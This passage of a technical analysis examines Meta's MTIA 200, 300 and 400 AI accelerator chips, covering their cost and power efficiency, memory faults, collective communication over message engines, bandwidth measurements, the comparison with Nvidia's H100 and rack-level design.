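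The paper gives no formula for the 44% and does not name the GPU or list the costs it counted, but it charts relative performance per unit of cost for nine production models. If a chip does r times as much work for the same cost, the same work costs 1/r as much, a saving of 1 − 1/r. The savings below use this formula.

| Model | Operations per candidate (millions) | Performance per cost (GPU = 1) | Implied saving | Performance per watt (GPU = 1) |
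|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC1 | 15 | 2.02 | 50% | 1.21 |
| LC2 | 50 | 1.52 | 34% | 0.91 |
| LC3 | 57 | 1.53 | 35% | 0.90 |
| LC4 | 91 | 1.68 | 40% | 1.01 |
| LC5 | 105 | 2.10 | 52% | 1.20 |
| HC1 | 480 | 1.80 | 44% | 1.06 |
| HC2 | 600 | 1.33 | 25% | 0.80 |
| HC3 | 940 | 1.70 | 41% | 1.02 |
| HC4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 28% | 0.83 |

The savings average 39%, somewhat below 44%, perhaps because Meta included more models or gave more weight to those that use the most chips. Either way, the average covers only models that Meta chose to move to MTIA, and Meta keeps unsuitable ones on GPUs.

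The MTIA 200's performance per watt averaged 0.99 times that of the GPUs, so it used about as much electricity for the same work. Most of the saving must therefore come from other costs, presumably the price of the hardware.

Small chips also helped because Meta has to keep spare capacity for peak traffic, and a partly idle large GPU wastes more than a small chip does. Performance per cost and per watt was 5–90% better in production than in tests that replayed recorded traffic.

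### Adapting the models

These results took a lot of engineering. One of Meta's five most important recommendation models, which brings in a significant share of the company's advertising revenue, initially ran on the MTIA 200 at half the GPU's performance per unit of cost. Eight months later it reached 1.8 times the GPU's level, according to the paper's text, although the chart shows 1.7 for what appears to be the same model. Meanwhile, other engineers had made the model nearly seven times as demanding, from 140 to 940 million operations per candidate.

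The team combined operations that shared an input, so that fewer intermediate results had to pass through the SRAM. It also grouped hundreds of small normalisation steps to avoid the overhead of launching each separately.

One proposed change to the model tripled the embedding inputs to its main network. On the MTIA 200, this cut throughput by 90% because the intermediate results no longer fit in SRAM. The team instead added two layers, which improved the predictions by a similar amount and kept the intermediate results small enough to fit.

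To score many advertisements for one person, the model had copied that person's data once per advertisement at the start. The team removed duplicated work by delaying the copying until the model needed to pair the data with each advertisement, which raised throughput by 17%. The team also merged two kinds of embedding lookup into one job, which cut the chip's 99th-percentile response time from 99 to 86 milliseconds.

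Meta has too many models to tune them all by hand, so it automated much of the process. For each dense layer, the software looks up similar layers in a database of past measurements instead of testing every version of the code. This made tuning up to 1,000 times faster, with results within 5% of those from an exhaustive search.

Some of the MTIA 200's features turned out to be of little use. INT8 doubles the peak speed of matrix multiplication, but converting the numbers reduced the gain to about 1.6-fold on large layers, and often to a few percent for a whole model. Meta kept most recommendation models in FP16, so the 177 trillion operations per second in the table is a better guide to the chip's speed than the 354 trillion. The chip can also double its speed by skipping half of a layer's parameters, but Meta rarely uses this because it makes predictions worse.

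### Faults in production

LPDDR has no built-in error-correcting code (ECC), the extra bits that let a computer detect and repair a flipped bit. The MTIA 200's memory controller can provide ECC, but this slows the chip. Meta's engineers did not know when they designed it whether they would need ECC, because recommendations are only predictions and a few errors might not have mattered.

Meta found memory errors in 24% of the first 1,700 servers it examined, usually on one card per server. It then deliberately flipped bits to test the effects. An error in an embedding index or in certain bits of a parameter could corrupt the model's output. Protecting only the sensitive parts of memory was a poor compromise, and checking the data in software was too slow. Meta therefore turned on error-correcting code (ECC) everywhere and accepted a 10–15% loss of throughput, which the published results already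 include.

A second fault, in the silicon, appeared in stress tests in 2024, when about 1% of servers lost contact with an MTIA chip. Meta found a similar problem in about 0.1% of production servers running certain models under heavy load. The chip's control processor was waiting to read from the host CPU's memory, but the reply was stuck behind earlier transfers that were waiting for the control processor, so none of them could proceed. Meta fixed this with a firmware update that moved the data the control processor needed into the chip's own SRAM.

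Meta can make such repairs quickly because it controls the firmware. A normal update takes 18 days to reach every server, but an emergency one can take three hours. Meta released 23 updates for the MTIA 200 in 2024, compared with one or two a year for its GPUs.

Meta had planned to run the chip at 1.1 GHz, but when it tested about 3,000 chips, almost as many passed at 1.35 GHz. The higher clock speed raised throughput by 5–20%. After six months in production, Meta cut the power it reserved for each rack by nearly 40%.

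### What the new chips keep and drop

The MTIA 300 and its successors still use processing elements (PEs). Meta lists two RISC-V cores, a dot product engine, a reduction engine and a data-movement engine in each PE, as in the earlier chips. Both cores can now process vectors, and a special function unit handles the non-linear functions. The MTIA 300 also has spare PEs, so Meta can still use a chip if some of its PEs are faulty.

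Meta has also kept its PyTorch-based software, including the approach it used in the MTIA 200's compiler for Triton, a programming language designed for GPUs. Training often needs PyTorch's eager mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. The MTIA 200 can start an eager-mode job in under a microsecond, and Coburn and colleagues said this let Meta develop software for future training chips.

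The new chips use HBM instead of LPDDR as their main memory, are built from several chiplets instead of a single die, and are no longer limited to inference. The MTIA 300's HBM is about 30 times as fast as the MTIA 200's LPDDR, and its compute and network circuits are on separate chiplets. Its 800-watt module uses about nine times the power of an MTIA 200. Small chips had saved Meta money because inference traffic rises and falls during the day, but a training job can keep large chips busy for as long as it runs.

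## MTIA 300: training recommendation models

Bland and colleagues write that the MTIA 300 emphasises memory and networking over arithmetic because Meta optimised it for recommendation models. At its peak rates, the chip can perform about 98 BF16 operations for each byte it reads from HBM. The figure is about 326 for the MTIA 400 and about 295 for Nvidia's H100, the GPU that Meta compares the MTIA 300 with.

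Meta uses the MTIA 300 for training, and the biggest changes from the MTIA 200 make the most sense for that purpose. XPU.pub, however, describes it as a recommendation-inference chip that can also handle training.

### The package

The MTIA 300's single compute chiplet has 72 processing elements in a 12-by-6 grid, only eight more than the MTIA 200, but each one is much faster. Dividing the chip's peak 16-bit speed by the number of processing elements gives about 8.3 trillion operations per second for each, compared with 2.8 trillion on the MTIA 200.

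Sixteen *message engines*, small processors that handle communication, sit at the edges of the compute chiplet, close to the cache and the HBM. Two network chiplets have six interfaces each, and each interface can send 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. The package also contains 216 GB of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM.

The large memory holds the embedding tables and also reduces communication. An AllReduce of the dense layers' gradients moves the same amount of data regardless of each chip's batch size, so a chip that processes twice as many examples per step sends half as much gradient data per example. Meta says the extra memory allows these larger batches and so reduces the number of chips a training job needs.

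Each MTIA 300 also has its own host CPU, whereas twelve MTIA 200s shared one. Meta uses the extra CPU capacity for numerically demanding parts of the optimiser, the program that updates the model's parameters based on gradients.

### Why the network interfaces are in the package

In most GPU servers, the network interface is a separate card, and data passes between it and the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection for components in a server. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. The MTIA 300's twelve network interfaces can carry 1.2 TB/s, about as much as 19 such links. The interfaces are in the package, so network data can go straight to the chip's cache or HBM.

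An MTIA 300 has 200 GB/s of bandwidth for traffic between racks, 48 times as much as an MTIA 200. According to XPU.pub, twelve MTIA 200s shared two 200-gigabit interfaces to the rest of the data centre, which comes to about 4 GB/s per chip. That was enough because most inference requests need only one chip or a few neighbouring ones.

Krishnamurthy and Bland's second reason, that the CPU has to mediate between the accelerator and the network in traditional GPU systems, doesn't hold for all of them. Bland and colleagues explain in their own paper that NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, lets programs on the GPU give work directly to the network interface. Such a system can avoid the CPU, but its data still crosses PCIe, and the communication programs take up some of the GPU's compute cores.

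All twelve interfaces use Ethernet and remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write to another's memory without involving the other machine's CPU. Meta can connect each interface to the switches within a rack or to those between racks, so it can change how many interfaces serve each network by rewiring them, without a new chip.

This flexibility helps explain why Meta's documents give different bandwidths for the same chip. The figure of 1 TB/s within the rack counts ten interfaces, while the initial set-up described by Bland and colleagues uses eight, for 800 GB/s. Meta could turn on the other two later if the extra bandwidth helped the models enough to justify the power and cost.

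### One AllReduce, step by step

The Hoot Collective Communications Library (HCCL), which Meta developed together with the chip, runs these exchanges. For an AllReduce, which gives every chip the sum of all the chips' values, HCCL can use a ring, where each chip sends data only to the next one.

Suppose four chips, A to D, have computed gradients for the same dense layers. Each divides its gradients into four blocks. For one parameter in block 1, the chips have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6.

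1. HCCL, running on each host CPU, compiles the operation into *subgraphs*. A subgraph is a list of work requests, such as to send, receive or add a block, along with the order in which they must happen. The CPU copies the subgraphs into the accelerator's HBM and takes no further part.
2. The accelerator's control core checks that any earlier work the AllReduce depends on has finished. It then assigns each subgraph to a message engine.
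3. The message engine's RISC-V core reads its subgraph from HBM and passes the first request to a network interface. Chip A sends its 1 to chip B.
4. B's network interface puts the 1 in B's memory. B's next request is an addition that depends on this data, so it can now start. A near-memory compute block, the part of the message engine that does arithmetic, adds the 1 to B's own 2, and B sends the result, 3, to C.
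5. C adds its own 3 and sends 6 to D, which adds its 6 and gets 12. The other blocks go round the ring at the same time from different starting points, so each chip now has the finished sums for one block.
6. The finished blocks go round the ring in three more rounds, with no further additions. All four chips end up with 12 for this parameter and with the correct sums for all the others.

In a ring of N chips, each chip sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its gradients. This is 1.5 times the size for four chips and 1.875 times for a full rack of sixteen. If each chip in a rack had 1 GB of gradients, it would send 1.875 GB, which would take about 2 milliseconds at 940 GB/s.

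Because the processing elements do none of this work, they can continue with the model's calculations. On a GPU, the additions and much of the coordination would run on the same cores as the model.

A message engine has only one core, so HCCL divides a large AllReduce into several rings and runs them on different engines. Any engine can use any network interface. When one subgraph depends on another, it waits until the other has written a particular number to memory.

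The near-memory compute blocks must add data at least as fast as it arrives to avoid slowing the network down. Each can process 128 bytes of each input per clock cycle, or 96 when all sixteen are busy. Together they handle 2.8 TB/s, more than twice the combined bandwidth of the twelve network interfaces.

They accept numbers in BF16, FP16 or 32-bit format, add them in 32 bits and convert the result back if necessary. This conversion can lose information. Just above 256, BF16 can represent only every second whole number, so 256 + 1 is rounded back to 256. Sending 32-bit numbers avoids most of this error but doubles the traffic compared with BF16. Meta says the chip's high network bandwidth lets it use more precise formats.

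Two smaller features prevent delays. If data arrives before the receiving chip has set aside a place for it, the receiver's network interface rejects it, and the sender has to wait longer after each failed attempt. HCCL can prevent this by making the sender wait for a signal before the first transfer, and it arranges later transfers so that a place is always ready. The chip can also reserve part of its cache for communication, so that data passing through does not displace data the model is using.

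### Express doorbells

To start an ordinary RDMA transfer, software writes a work request to a queue in memory, then notifies the network interface by writing to a special address on it, called a doorbell. The interface has to read the request from memory before it can fetch the data.

On the MTIA 300, the message engine writes the whole request to the doorbell address. The interface keeps the request in its own memory and can start immediately. Krishnamurthy and Bland say this saves about 800 nanoseconds per operation.

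The benefit is relatively greater for small transfers. One interface sends 4 kilobytes in about 41 nanoseconds, and the time saved is about twenty times that. For 100 megabytes, which takes a millisecond to send, the time saved is less than 0.1% of the sending time.

The disadvantage is that the interface has a fixed amount of memory for requests and connections. Many network cards can move rarely used connections to main memory, but Meta left this out because it would have made the chip larger and more complicated. HCCL therefore reuses idle connections and chooses algorithms that need few connections. Bland and colleagues say that Meta's workloads stay well below the limit.

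### Measured bandwidth

Bland and colleagues first recorded the communication between chips in two real recommendation-training jobs, one on 40 chips and one on 256. Both jobs relied mainly on medium and large exchanges, with AllToAll used for embeddings, AllReduce for gradients and AllGather for the optimiser. They then measured these three operations on working chips, using up to 128 chips and a 32-core AMD processor as the host. They ran each test 1,000 times after 100 warm-up runs.

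Within one rack, the chips exchanged data at up to 940 GB/s. The timing excluded copying instructions from the host and scheduling by the control core, which normally happen while the chip is busy with earlier work. This makes little difference for large exchanges, but the results for smaller ones are a best case.

The 940 GB/s figure exceeds the 800 GB/s that the paper gives for traffic within the rack, although the paper says tests on fewer than 16 chips used only that network. The chips may also have used their two scale-out interfaces for this traffic, which would raise the limit to 1 TB/s. Or Meta may have run some tests with ten interfaces on the rack's network.

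For 128 chips in eight racks, AllGather reached 838 GB/s, although each chip had only 200 GB/s between racks. HCCL did this by sending as little as possible over the slower network between racks. In an AllGather, each chip starts with one piece of data and needs the other 127, including 112 from other racks. The sixteen chips in a rack all need the same 112 pieces, so each can fetch seven and share them with the other fifteen. Each chip then receives seven pieces over the slower network and 120 over the faster one. If every chip fetched all 112 itself, the slower network would limit the total rate to about 227 GB/s.

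With 800 GB/s inside the rack, this method could reach at most 847 GB/s. The measured 838 GB/s is just below that limit, which suggests Meta ran this test with eight interfaces on the rack's network.

AllToAll cannot use the same method, because every chip needs different data. On 32 chips in two racks, about half of the data must leave the rack, so 200 GB/s between racks allows a total of about 400 GB/s. On 128 chips, seven-eighths must leave, and the limit falls to about 229 GB/s. Bland and colleagues report that AllToAll takes more communication time than any other operation in recommendation models. The bandwidth between racks therefore matters more for large training jobs than the 838 GB/s result suggests.

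### Calculating and communicating at the same time

Bland and colleagues tested whether communication slowed the processing elements by running a large matrix multiplication on 16 chips while the message engines carried out 100 collective operations in a row. They repeated the test with different operations and amounts of data. The multiplication slowed by at most about 0.5%, and the communication ran about as fast as it did alone. Krishnamurthy and Bland say that GPUs can slow by over 20% in this situation.

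The 0.5% corresponded to about one trillion operations per second, so the multiplication ran at roughly 200 trillion, a third of the chip's BF16 peak. Either the test used a more precise and therefore slower number format, or the multiplication ran far below the hardware's limit.

Matrix multiplication is also a favourable case, because it reuses data many times after reading it from memory. Bland and colleagues think the small loss arose because the network interfaces were also using the HBM. A chip that sends and receives 1 TB/s can use up to 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about a third of the MTIA 300's total, unless the cache supplies some of the data. Embedding lookups need a lot of memory bandwidth, so they could slow down by more than 0.5%.

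Even so, the test supports Meta's main reason for adding the message engines. When Meta trained GEM on GPUs, communication used some of the compute cores, and the engines were meant to prevent that.

Nvidia has other ways to move this work off the GPU's cores. Its SHARP technology adds up data inside network switches, and its BlueField processors can run communication programs beside the network interface. Both are outside the GPU, whereas Meta's engines are in the same package as the memory they use.

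### Small messages

Preparing a collective operation takes time, even when it moves little data. Bland and colleagues measured this preparation time with an operation that only copied 4 kilobytes within one chip, so that network delays would not affect the result.

| Stage | Time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Copying instructions from the host to the chip | 17.1 |
| Handling the event markers that coordinate and time work | 3.6 |
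| Dispatch by the control core | 2.9 |
| Execution by the message engine | 1.1 |

In training, the chip usually hides the first delay by copying the instructions while it does other work. The host also has time to compile operations in advance, and reusing one it has already compiled takes less than 10 microseconds.

Language-model inference leaves less time for preparation. If a batch of 64 tokens passes through a layer with 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, the chips exchange only about half a megabyte. Sending this at 940 GB/s takes about 0.6 microseconds, much less than the control core needs to dispatch the operation. The next layer has to wait for the result, and the delay recurs in every layer for every token.

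For small messages, Bland and colleagues wrote versions of AllReduce and AllToAll that run on the processing elements and bypass the usual scheduling. Both finished in under 6 microseconds within one rack. Meta thus got its best results for these messages by returning to the approach that GPU libraries use, which is to run communication on the compute cores.

In these versions, every chip writes to all the others at once. A ring of sixteen chips needs 30 rounds for an AllReduce, and each round has to wait for the one before. If each chip instead sends all its data to the other fifteen, it sends eight times as much as in a ring but needs only one round. For a few kilobytes, sending the extra data takes much less time than the extra rounds would.

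A processing element takes about 450 nanoseconds longer than a message engine to send a request because it has to build and track the request. Sending from the processing element still saves time overall because it avoids the control core. Bland and colleagues found that the remaining delay came mainly from the network's round-trip time, which software can do little to reduce.

Mixture-of-experts models cause a further delay because the amount of data to send to each expert is not determined until the router has chosen the experts for each token. The host would normally wait for this result before preparing the AllToAll. HCCL can instead prepare the operation in advance and have the chip fill in the amounts once the router has finished.

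HCCL can also start the AllToAll early and make it wait until the processing elements change a value in memory. In one example, the AllToAll lasted 123 microseconds but held up the model's calculations for only 31 microseconds, because it spent the rest of the time waiting for the router's result.

Meta developed these methods partly for later chips, because the MTIA 300 is mainly used for training. Bland and colleagues took their measurements on working MTIA 300s, but they tested communication by itself and did not report how fast a complete language model ran.

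### Comparison with the H100

The table compares the MTIA 300 with Nvidia's standard 80 GB H100 module. All figures are peak specifications and assume that the H100 isn't using its option to skip part of a layer's parameters.

| | MTIA 300 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (PFLOPS) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| FP8 (PFLOPS) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 80 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 3.35 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one way (TB/s) | up to 1 | 0.45 |
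| Usual scale-up domain (chips) | 16 | 8 |
| Module power (W) | 800 | 700 |

Bland and colleagues reproduce a comparison of the MTIA 300's and H100's communication speeds from another Meta paper, presented at the ISCA computer-architecture conference in 2026. The MTIA 300 was clearly faster with 16 or more accelerators or with messages over 16 megabytes. The authors attribute this to its larger scale-up domain and to its having 2.2 times the H100's scale-up bandwidth. That ratio matches the 1 TB/s version of the MTIA 300, since 800 GB/s would be only about 1.8 times the H100's bandwidth.

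The H100 tended to be faster for small messages. This matters little for the recommendation models Meta measured, which mostly exchange larger amounts of data. It would matter more for language-model inference, where a message could plausibly be half a megabyte and 16 megabytes would be large.

Meta also reports that in production, on a recommendation model with 150 billion parameters, 40 MTIA 300s completed their communication 3.9 times faster than an equivalent GPU cluster. Meta does not name the GPU or explain what made the cluster equivalent.

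At 32 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 600 GB, which three MTIA 300s could hold. Training also needs memory for the optimiser and intermediate results, but 40 chips have 8.6 TB in total. Meta therefore probably used 40 mainly to train faster.

Much of the gain may come from the chip's network bandwidth. H100 clusters commonly have one 400-gigabit interface per GPU, or 50 GB/s, and the MTIA 300 has four times as much bandwidth between racks. If Meta compared it with such a cluster, the extra bandwidth alone could have produced most of the 3.9-fold improvement, and it is hard to tell how much the message engines added.

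The 3.9-fold speedup applies to communication, not to the whole training step. If GPUs spend a share c of each step waiting for communication, the whole step would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − c + c/3.9). That is 1.17 if the wait takes 20% of the step and 1.59 if it takes half. Speeding up communication that already happens during calculations would not shorten the step. These examples assume that the two chips calculate equally fast, but the MTIA 300's peak arithmetic speed is only about 60% of the H100's.

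At Hot Chips in August, Meta's engineers said the MTIA 300 matched GPUs in performance at a competitive total cost of ownership, according to ServeTheHome. They also reported a speedup of over 1.8 times in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, and in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. They credited the chip's memory and cache bandwidth and its purpose-built units.

These two results are hard to reconcile. A training step consists almost entirely of the two passes and communication between chips, so a chip 1.8 times as fast in both passes should outperform a GPU overall rather than match it. The 1.8 figure may apply only to certain operations, such as embedding lookups, or to certain models. ServeTheHome, which reported live from the talk, does not say which GPU or models Meta used.

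Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022 and was already selling its faster Blackwell GPUs when Meta put the MTIA 300 into production. An advantage over the H100 therefore does not show that the MTIA 300 is better than the GPUs Meta could have bought instead. Meta would also need to compare what each chip costs for the same training work, and ServeTheHome's account of the talk includes no cost figures.

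## MTIA 400: a general chip in a 72-chip rack

The MTIA 300's emphasis on memory and networking suits recommendation training, but generative models also need very large matrix multiplications. For the MTIA 400, Meta increased arithmetic throughput fivefold, connected 72 chips on the fast network instead of 16, and added new hardware for embedding tables. Meta describes it as the first MTIA chip meant to compete with leading commercial products on raw performance as well as cost. Most public details of its design come from Meta's Hot Chips talk in August 2026, which ServeTheHome reported live.

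### The package

Two compute chiplets sit in the middle of the package, with eight stacks of HBM3E beside them and two network chiplets along one edge. A system-on-chip (SoC) chiplet on the opposite edge connects the accelerator to its host CPU over PCIe 6.0, which is twice as fast per lane as PCIe 5.0.

Each compute chiplet has an 8-by-6 grid of processing elements, plus a spare row that can replace faulty elements, as on the MTIA 300. The whole chip has 96 elements, not counting spares. Suppose each element had a 2% chance of a defect, a figure invented for illustration. Without spares, all 48 elements would work in only 38% of chiplets. With the spare row, more than 90% of chiplets would be usable, even if a spare could replace only an element in its own column. A small amount of extra silicon can therefore be worth its cost.

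The eight memory stacks hold 36 GB each. Their combined bandwidth is 9.2 TB/s in the March table and 9.4 TB/s in the August talk. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, so eight stacks would provide the March figure if each connection carried 9.0 gigabits per second, and the August figure if each carried 9.2. Meta may have chosen slightly faster memory after March. The two figures differ by only about 2%, and the calculations below use the March figure unless noted.

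The on-chip network is a two-dimensional mesh, in which data travels from junction to junction. A transfer between opposite corners of an 8-by-6 grid takes twelve steps, and the links in the middle get the most traffic. If all 48 elements sent data to random destinations, each middle link would carry the full output of two elements. Meta therefore built in several kinds of congestion control. ServeTheHome mentions leaky buckets, a standard technique that queues bursts of data and releases them at a steady rate, so that one busy sender does not block the others.

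### Denser processing elements

The MTIA 400 has only a third more processing elements than the MTIA 300, so most of the fivefold increase in arithmetic throughput comes from faster elements. The table gives figures per element and per watt, calculated from Meta's peak specifications.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute chiplets | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Working processing elements | 72 | 96 | 1.33 |
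| FP8 operations per second (trillions) | 1,200 | 6,000 | 5 |
| FP8 operations per second per element (trillions) | 16.7 | 62.5 | 3.75 |
| FP8 operations per second per watt (trillions) | 1.5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| HBM bandwidth per element (GB/s) | 85 | 96 | 1.13 |
| HBM bandwidth per watt (GB/s) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

Ninety-six of the MTIA 300's elements would reach only 1.6 PFLOPS. The MTIA 400's other 4.4 PFLOPS come from what ServeTheHome calls a denser MAC array. A multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The dot product engine consists mainly of a large array of these units.

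The 3.75-fold gain per element also includes any change in clock speed. An MTIA 200 element performs 1,024 16-bit multiplications per cycle. If Meta doubled this to 2,048 for the MTIA 300 and then quadrupled it to 8,192 for the MTIA 400, the two chips would reach their listed BF16 peaks at about 2.0 and 1.9 GHz. The whole gain would then come from extra multipliers. These clock speeds are plausible, but the per-cycle figures for the two newer chips are guesses.

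Larger arrays can reuse data more. To compute a tile of m by n results, an element needs m rows of one matrix and n columns of the other, and performs mn/(m + n) multiplications for each number it loads. That is 16 for a 32-by-32 tile and 32 for a 64-by-64 one. Each element also needs its own cores and control circuits, which take up a smaller share of the silicon when it has more multipliers. But small matrices can leave much of a large array idle, which is more likely with the small dense layers of older recommendation models than with a language model.

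Unlike the MTIA 300, the chip can also multiply four-bit MX4 numbers in hardware, at twice its FP8 speed. Another new format, for training, shares one scale factor across a 16-by-16 block of 8-bit numbers.

Arithmetic speed grew more than memory bandwidth from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 400. With BF16 parameters, and ignoring the users' key-value caches, decode becomes limited by arithmetic instead of memory bandwidth at about 98 simultaneous users on the MTIA 300 and 326 on the MTIA 400. Shorter formats barely change these numbers, because halving the bits doubles both the arithmetic speed and the number of parameters the chip can fetch per second. The MTIA 400 therefore works best in prefill, or in decode with several hundred users at once.

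### Gather operations and embedding caches

Each element's special function unit also converts numbers between formats, and on the MTIA 400 it has a dedicated *gather* operation. A gather reads the numbers stored at a list of positions and packs them into one list. If the positions are 7, 2 and 9, it returns the seventh, second and ninth numbers.

The unit can gather 64 scattered numbers in a single clock cycle. Recommendation models do many such reads, as do mixture-of-experts models when they collect the tokens that the router has assigned to each expert. The operation helps only once the data is near the processing element, because it does not make the HBM faster.

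Meta added two types of cache for the embedding tables. ServeTheHome names one, the *host embedding cache*, which keeps the most frequently used parts of the tables close to the accelerator. The name suggests that the full tables are in the host CPU's memory, which is slower to reach but much cheaper than HBM.

Suppose a model has 2 TB of embeddings and a tenth of the rows receive 90% of the lookups. Those rows would take up 200 GB and fit in the HBM of one MTIA 400, although the cache may be smaller or somewhere else on the chip. The other 10% of lookups have to go to the host. A 16-lane PCIe 6.0 link carries about 128 GB/s in each direction, enough for 500 million 256-byte rows per second, so the chip could handle up to 5 billion lookups per second in total. At a hit rate of 99%, the link would allow 50 billion, but the HBM would become the limit first.

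Such a cache is more useful on the MTIA 400 than it would have been on the MTIA 300, because the MTIA 400 has five times the peak arithmetic but only a third more memory. One of the training jobs that Bland and colleagues recorded ran on 256 MTIA 300s, with 55 TB of HBM in total. Fifty-two MTIA 400s would match their peak arithmetic, but 192 would be needed to match their memory. If host memory can hold the rarely used rows, Meta can choose the number of chips based on how much arithmetic a job needs.

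### Seventy-two chips in one domain

A rack of MTIA 200s also held 72 chips. According to The Next Platform's *With MTIA v2 Chip, Meta Can Do AI Inference, But Not Training*, the chips were in three enclosures of 24, and PCIe switches linked them to each other and to their hosts. Each MTIA 200 had eight PCIe 5.0 lanes, or about 32 GB/s in each direction. An MTIA 400 can send 1.2 TB/s to the other chips in its rack, about 37 times as much.

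Each tray holds four MTIA 400s, so 72 chips need 18 trays. The chips communicate over Ethernet through a switched backplane, a set of fixed connections from the trays to network switches. Wiring every chip directly to every other would take 2,556 links. With switches, a chip can use its full bandwidth to reach any one of the others, or divide it among all 71.

| | One MTIA 400 | Rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|
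| MX4 (PFLOPS) | 12 | 864 |
| FP8/MX8 (PFLOPS) | 6 | 432 |
| BF16 (PFLOPS) | 3 | 216 |
| HBM capacity (TB) | 0.288 | 20.7 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 9.2 | 662 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one way (TB/s) | 1.2 | 86.4 |
| Scale-out bandwidth, one way (TB/s) | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Accelerator module power (kW) | 1.2 | 86.4 |

The rack totals are 72 times the peak for one chip, and a real model would achieve less than that because the chips have to wait for each other.

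A model with a trillion BF16 parameters takes up 2 TB, so it would barely fit on seven chips. Using the whole rack leaves room for the users' caches and makes the model faster, because 72 chips can read every parameter once in about 3 milliseconds, while seven would need about 31.

A larger domain makes some exchanges slower, though. A ring AllReduce takes 142 rounds on 72 chips, compared with 30 on 16. If every chip sends its data directly to all the others, each must send 71 copies. For the half-megabyte messages typical of language-model inference, that is about 37 megabytes per chip, which takes 31 microseconds at full speed. Bland and colleagues measured times of under 6 microseconds on MTIA 300s within one 16-chip rack, so those times do not apply to a full rack of MTIA 400s. Operators can avoid much of this slowdown by splitting each layer over a smaller group of chips.

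The MTIA 400 still has message engines to run these exchanges, but traffic to other racks now goes through a PCIe switch. Meta had presented avoiding PCIe as one of the main benefits of putting the network in the package on the MTIA 300. The MTIA 400's 1.2 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth equals that of all twelve network interfaces on an MTIA 300, so Meta probably kept the same number and uses them all for traffic within the rack.

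Each chip also has half the MTIA 300's bandwidth between racks. Whether this matters for recommendation training depends on the size of the job. The table is based on the same reasoning as for the MTIA 300's AllToAll, where the share of data that leaves the rack sets the limit.

| Chips in the job | MTIA 300: data leaving the rack | MTIA 300: AllToAll limit (GB/s per chip) | MTIA 400: data leaving the rack | MTIA 400: AllToAll limit (GB/s per chip) |
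|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 75% | 267 | none | 1,200 |
| 144 | 89% | 225 | 50% | 200 |
| 288 | 94% | 212 | 75% | 133 |

A job that fits in one rack could exchange embeddings more than four times as fast on the MTIA 400 as on the MTIA 300. At 144 chips the two are about equally fast, and beyond that the MTIA 300 is faster per chip. The MTIA 400 needs fewer chips for the same arithmetic, so more jobs will fit in one rack. But for the largest recommendation-training jobs, it is a less clear improvement than its peak speed suggests.

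### Cooling the rack in older buildings

About 2 litres of water per second can carry away the 86 kilowatts of heat from one rack's accelerator modules if the water warms by 10°C. Air warming by the same amount would have to flow at about 7 cubic metres per second. Liquid cooling is therefore much more practical for chips packed this closely, but many of Meta's data centres have no liquid supply for their racks.

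Meta cools the MTIA 400 with *air-assisted liquid cooling*. Liquid carries heat from the chips to neighbouring cooling racks, where radiators and fans transfer it to the air. The building's ordinary air cooling then has to remove all of that heat, and the cooling racks take up floor space. The MTIA 400 can also use facility liquid cooling, in which the building supplies the liquid, but Meta says the air-assisted version lets it deploy the chips quickly in older data centres.

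Meta had already used the method in its racks for Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to Wccftech's *Meta’s Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA’s Blackwell GB200 NVL72*. At Hot Chips (2025), Meta explained that a controller in each rack regulates the flow of liquid. Sensors at key components, in the trays, in the rack and on the floor detect leaks, and the controller's response depends on where the leak is and how bad it is.

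The same talk listed a 94-kilowatt version of Meta's high-power rack. Seventy-two MTIA 400 modules at full rated power would use 92% of that, leaving under 8 kilowatts for everything else. To use this rack, Meta would have to rely on the chips drawing less than their rating, put some equipment elsewhere or raise the rack's power limit. The first option is realistic for some workloads, since Meta found that its MTIA 200 racks needed much less power than it had reserved.

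### Gains over the MTIA 200

At Hot Chips, Meta compared the MTIA 400's peak specifications with those of the MTIA 200, its previous inference chip. It reported over 15 times the FP16 compute, 46 times the memory bandwidth and 5 times the SRAM bandwidth. The listed 16-bit figures, 3 PFLOPS and 177 trillion operations per second, give a compute ratio of about 17. The memory ratio fits the August bandwidth of 9.4 TB/s, because 9.2 TB/s would be only 45 times the MTIA 200's 204.8 GB/s.

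Much of the gain comes from building a far larger chip. The MTIA 400's module power is 14 times the MTIA 200's thermal design power, so its peak 16-bit arithmetic per watt is only about 1.2 times as high. Its memory bandwidth per watt is about 3.3 times as high because it uses HBM instead of LPDDR.

The change in memory should also make the chip easier to program. The MTIA 400's SRAM bandwidth is about 13.5 TB/s, five times the MTIA 200's but only 1.4 times that of its own HBM, so running out of SRAM should slow programs much less than it did on the MTIA 200. But SRAM bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic throughput. To reach its peak, the chip now has to perform about 220 16-bit operations for every byte it reads from SRAM, compared with 66 on the MTIA 200, so programs must reuse data more within each processing element.

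Meta has offered no application results to support its statement that the MTIA 400 is competitive with leading commercial products. Neither the March post nor ServeTheHome's account of the August talk gives a measured speed for any model on the chip, such as tokens per second or training step time. The measured results Meta reported in August are all for the MTIA 300.

The MTIA 400 could run far below its peak speed, especially on recommendation models. Meta reached 20–25% of peak when it trained GEM on GPUs. At that rate, an MTIA 400 would deliver 0.6 to 0.75 PFLOPS in BF16, roughly the peak speed of an MTIA 300.

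## MTIA 450 and 500: memory and number formats for inference

When an MTIA 400 generates a language model's answer for one user, most of its arithmetic units sit idle because the memory cannot deliver the model's parameters fast enough. For the MTIA 450 and 500, Meta mainly increased memory bandwidth and the speed of four-bit arithmetic.

### The speed limit in decode

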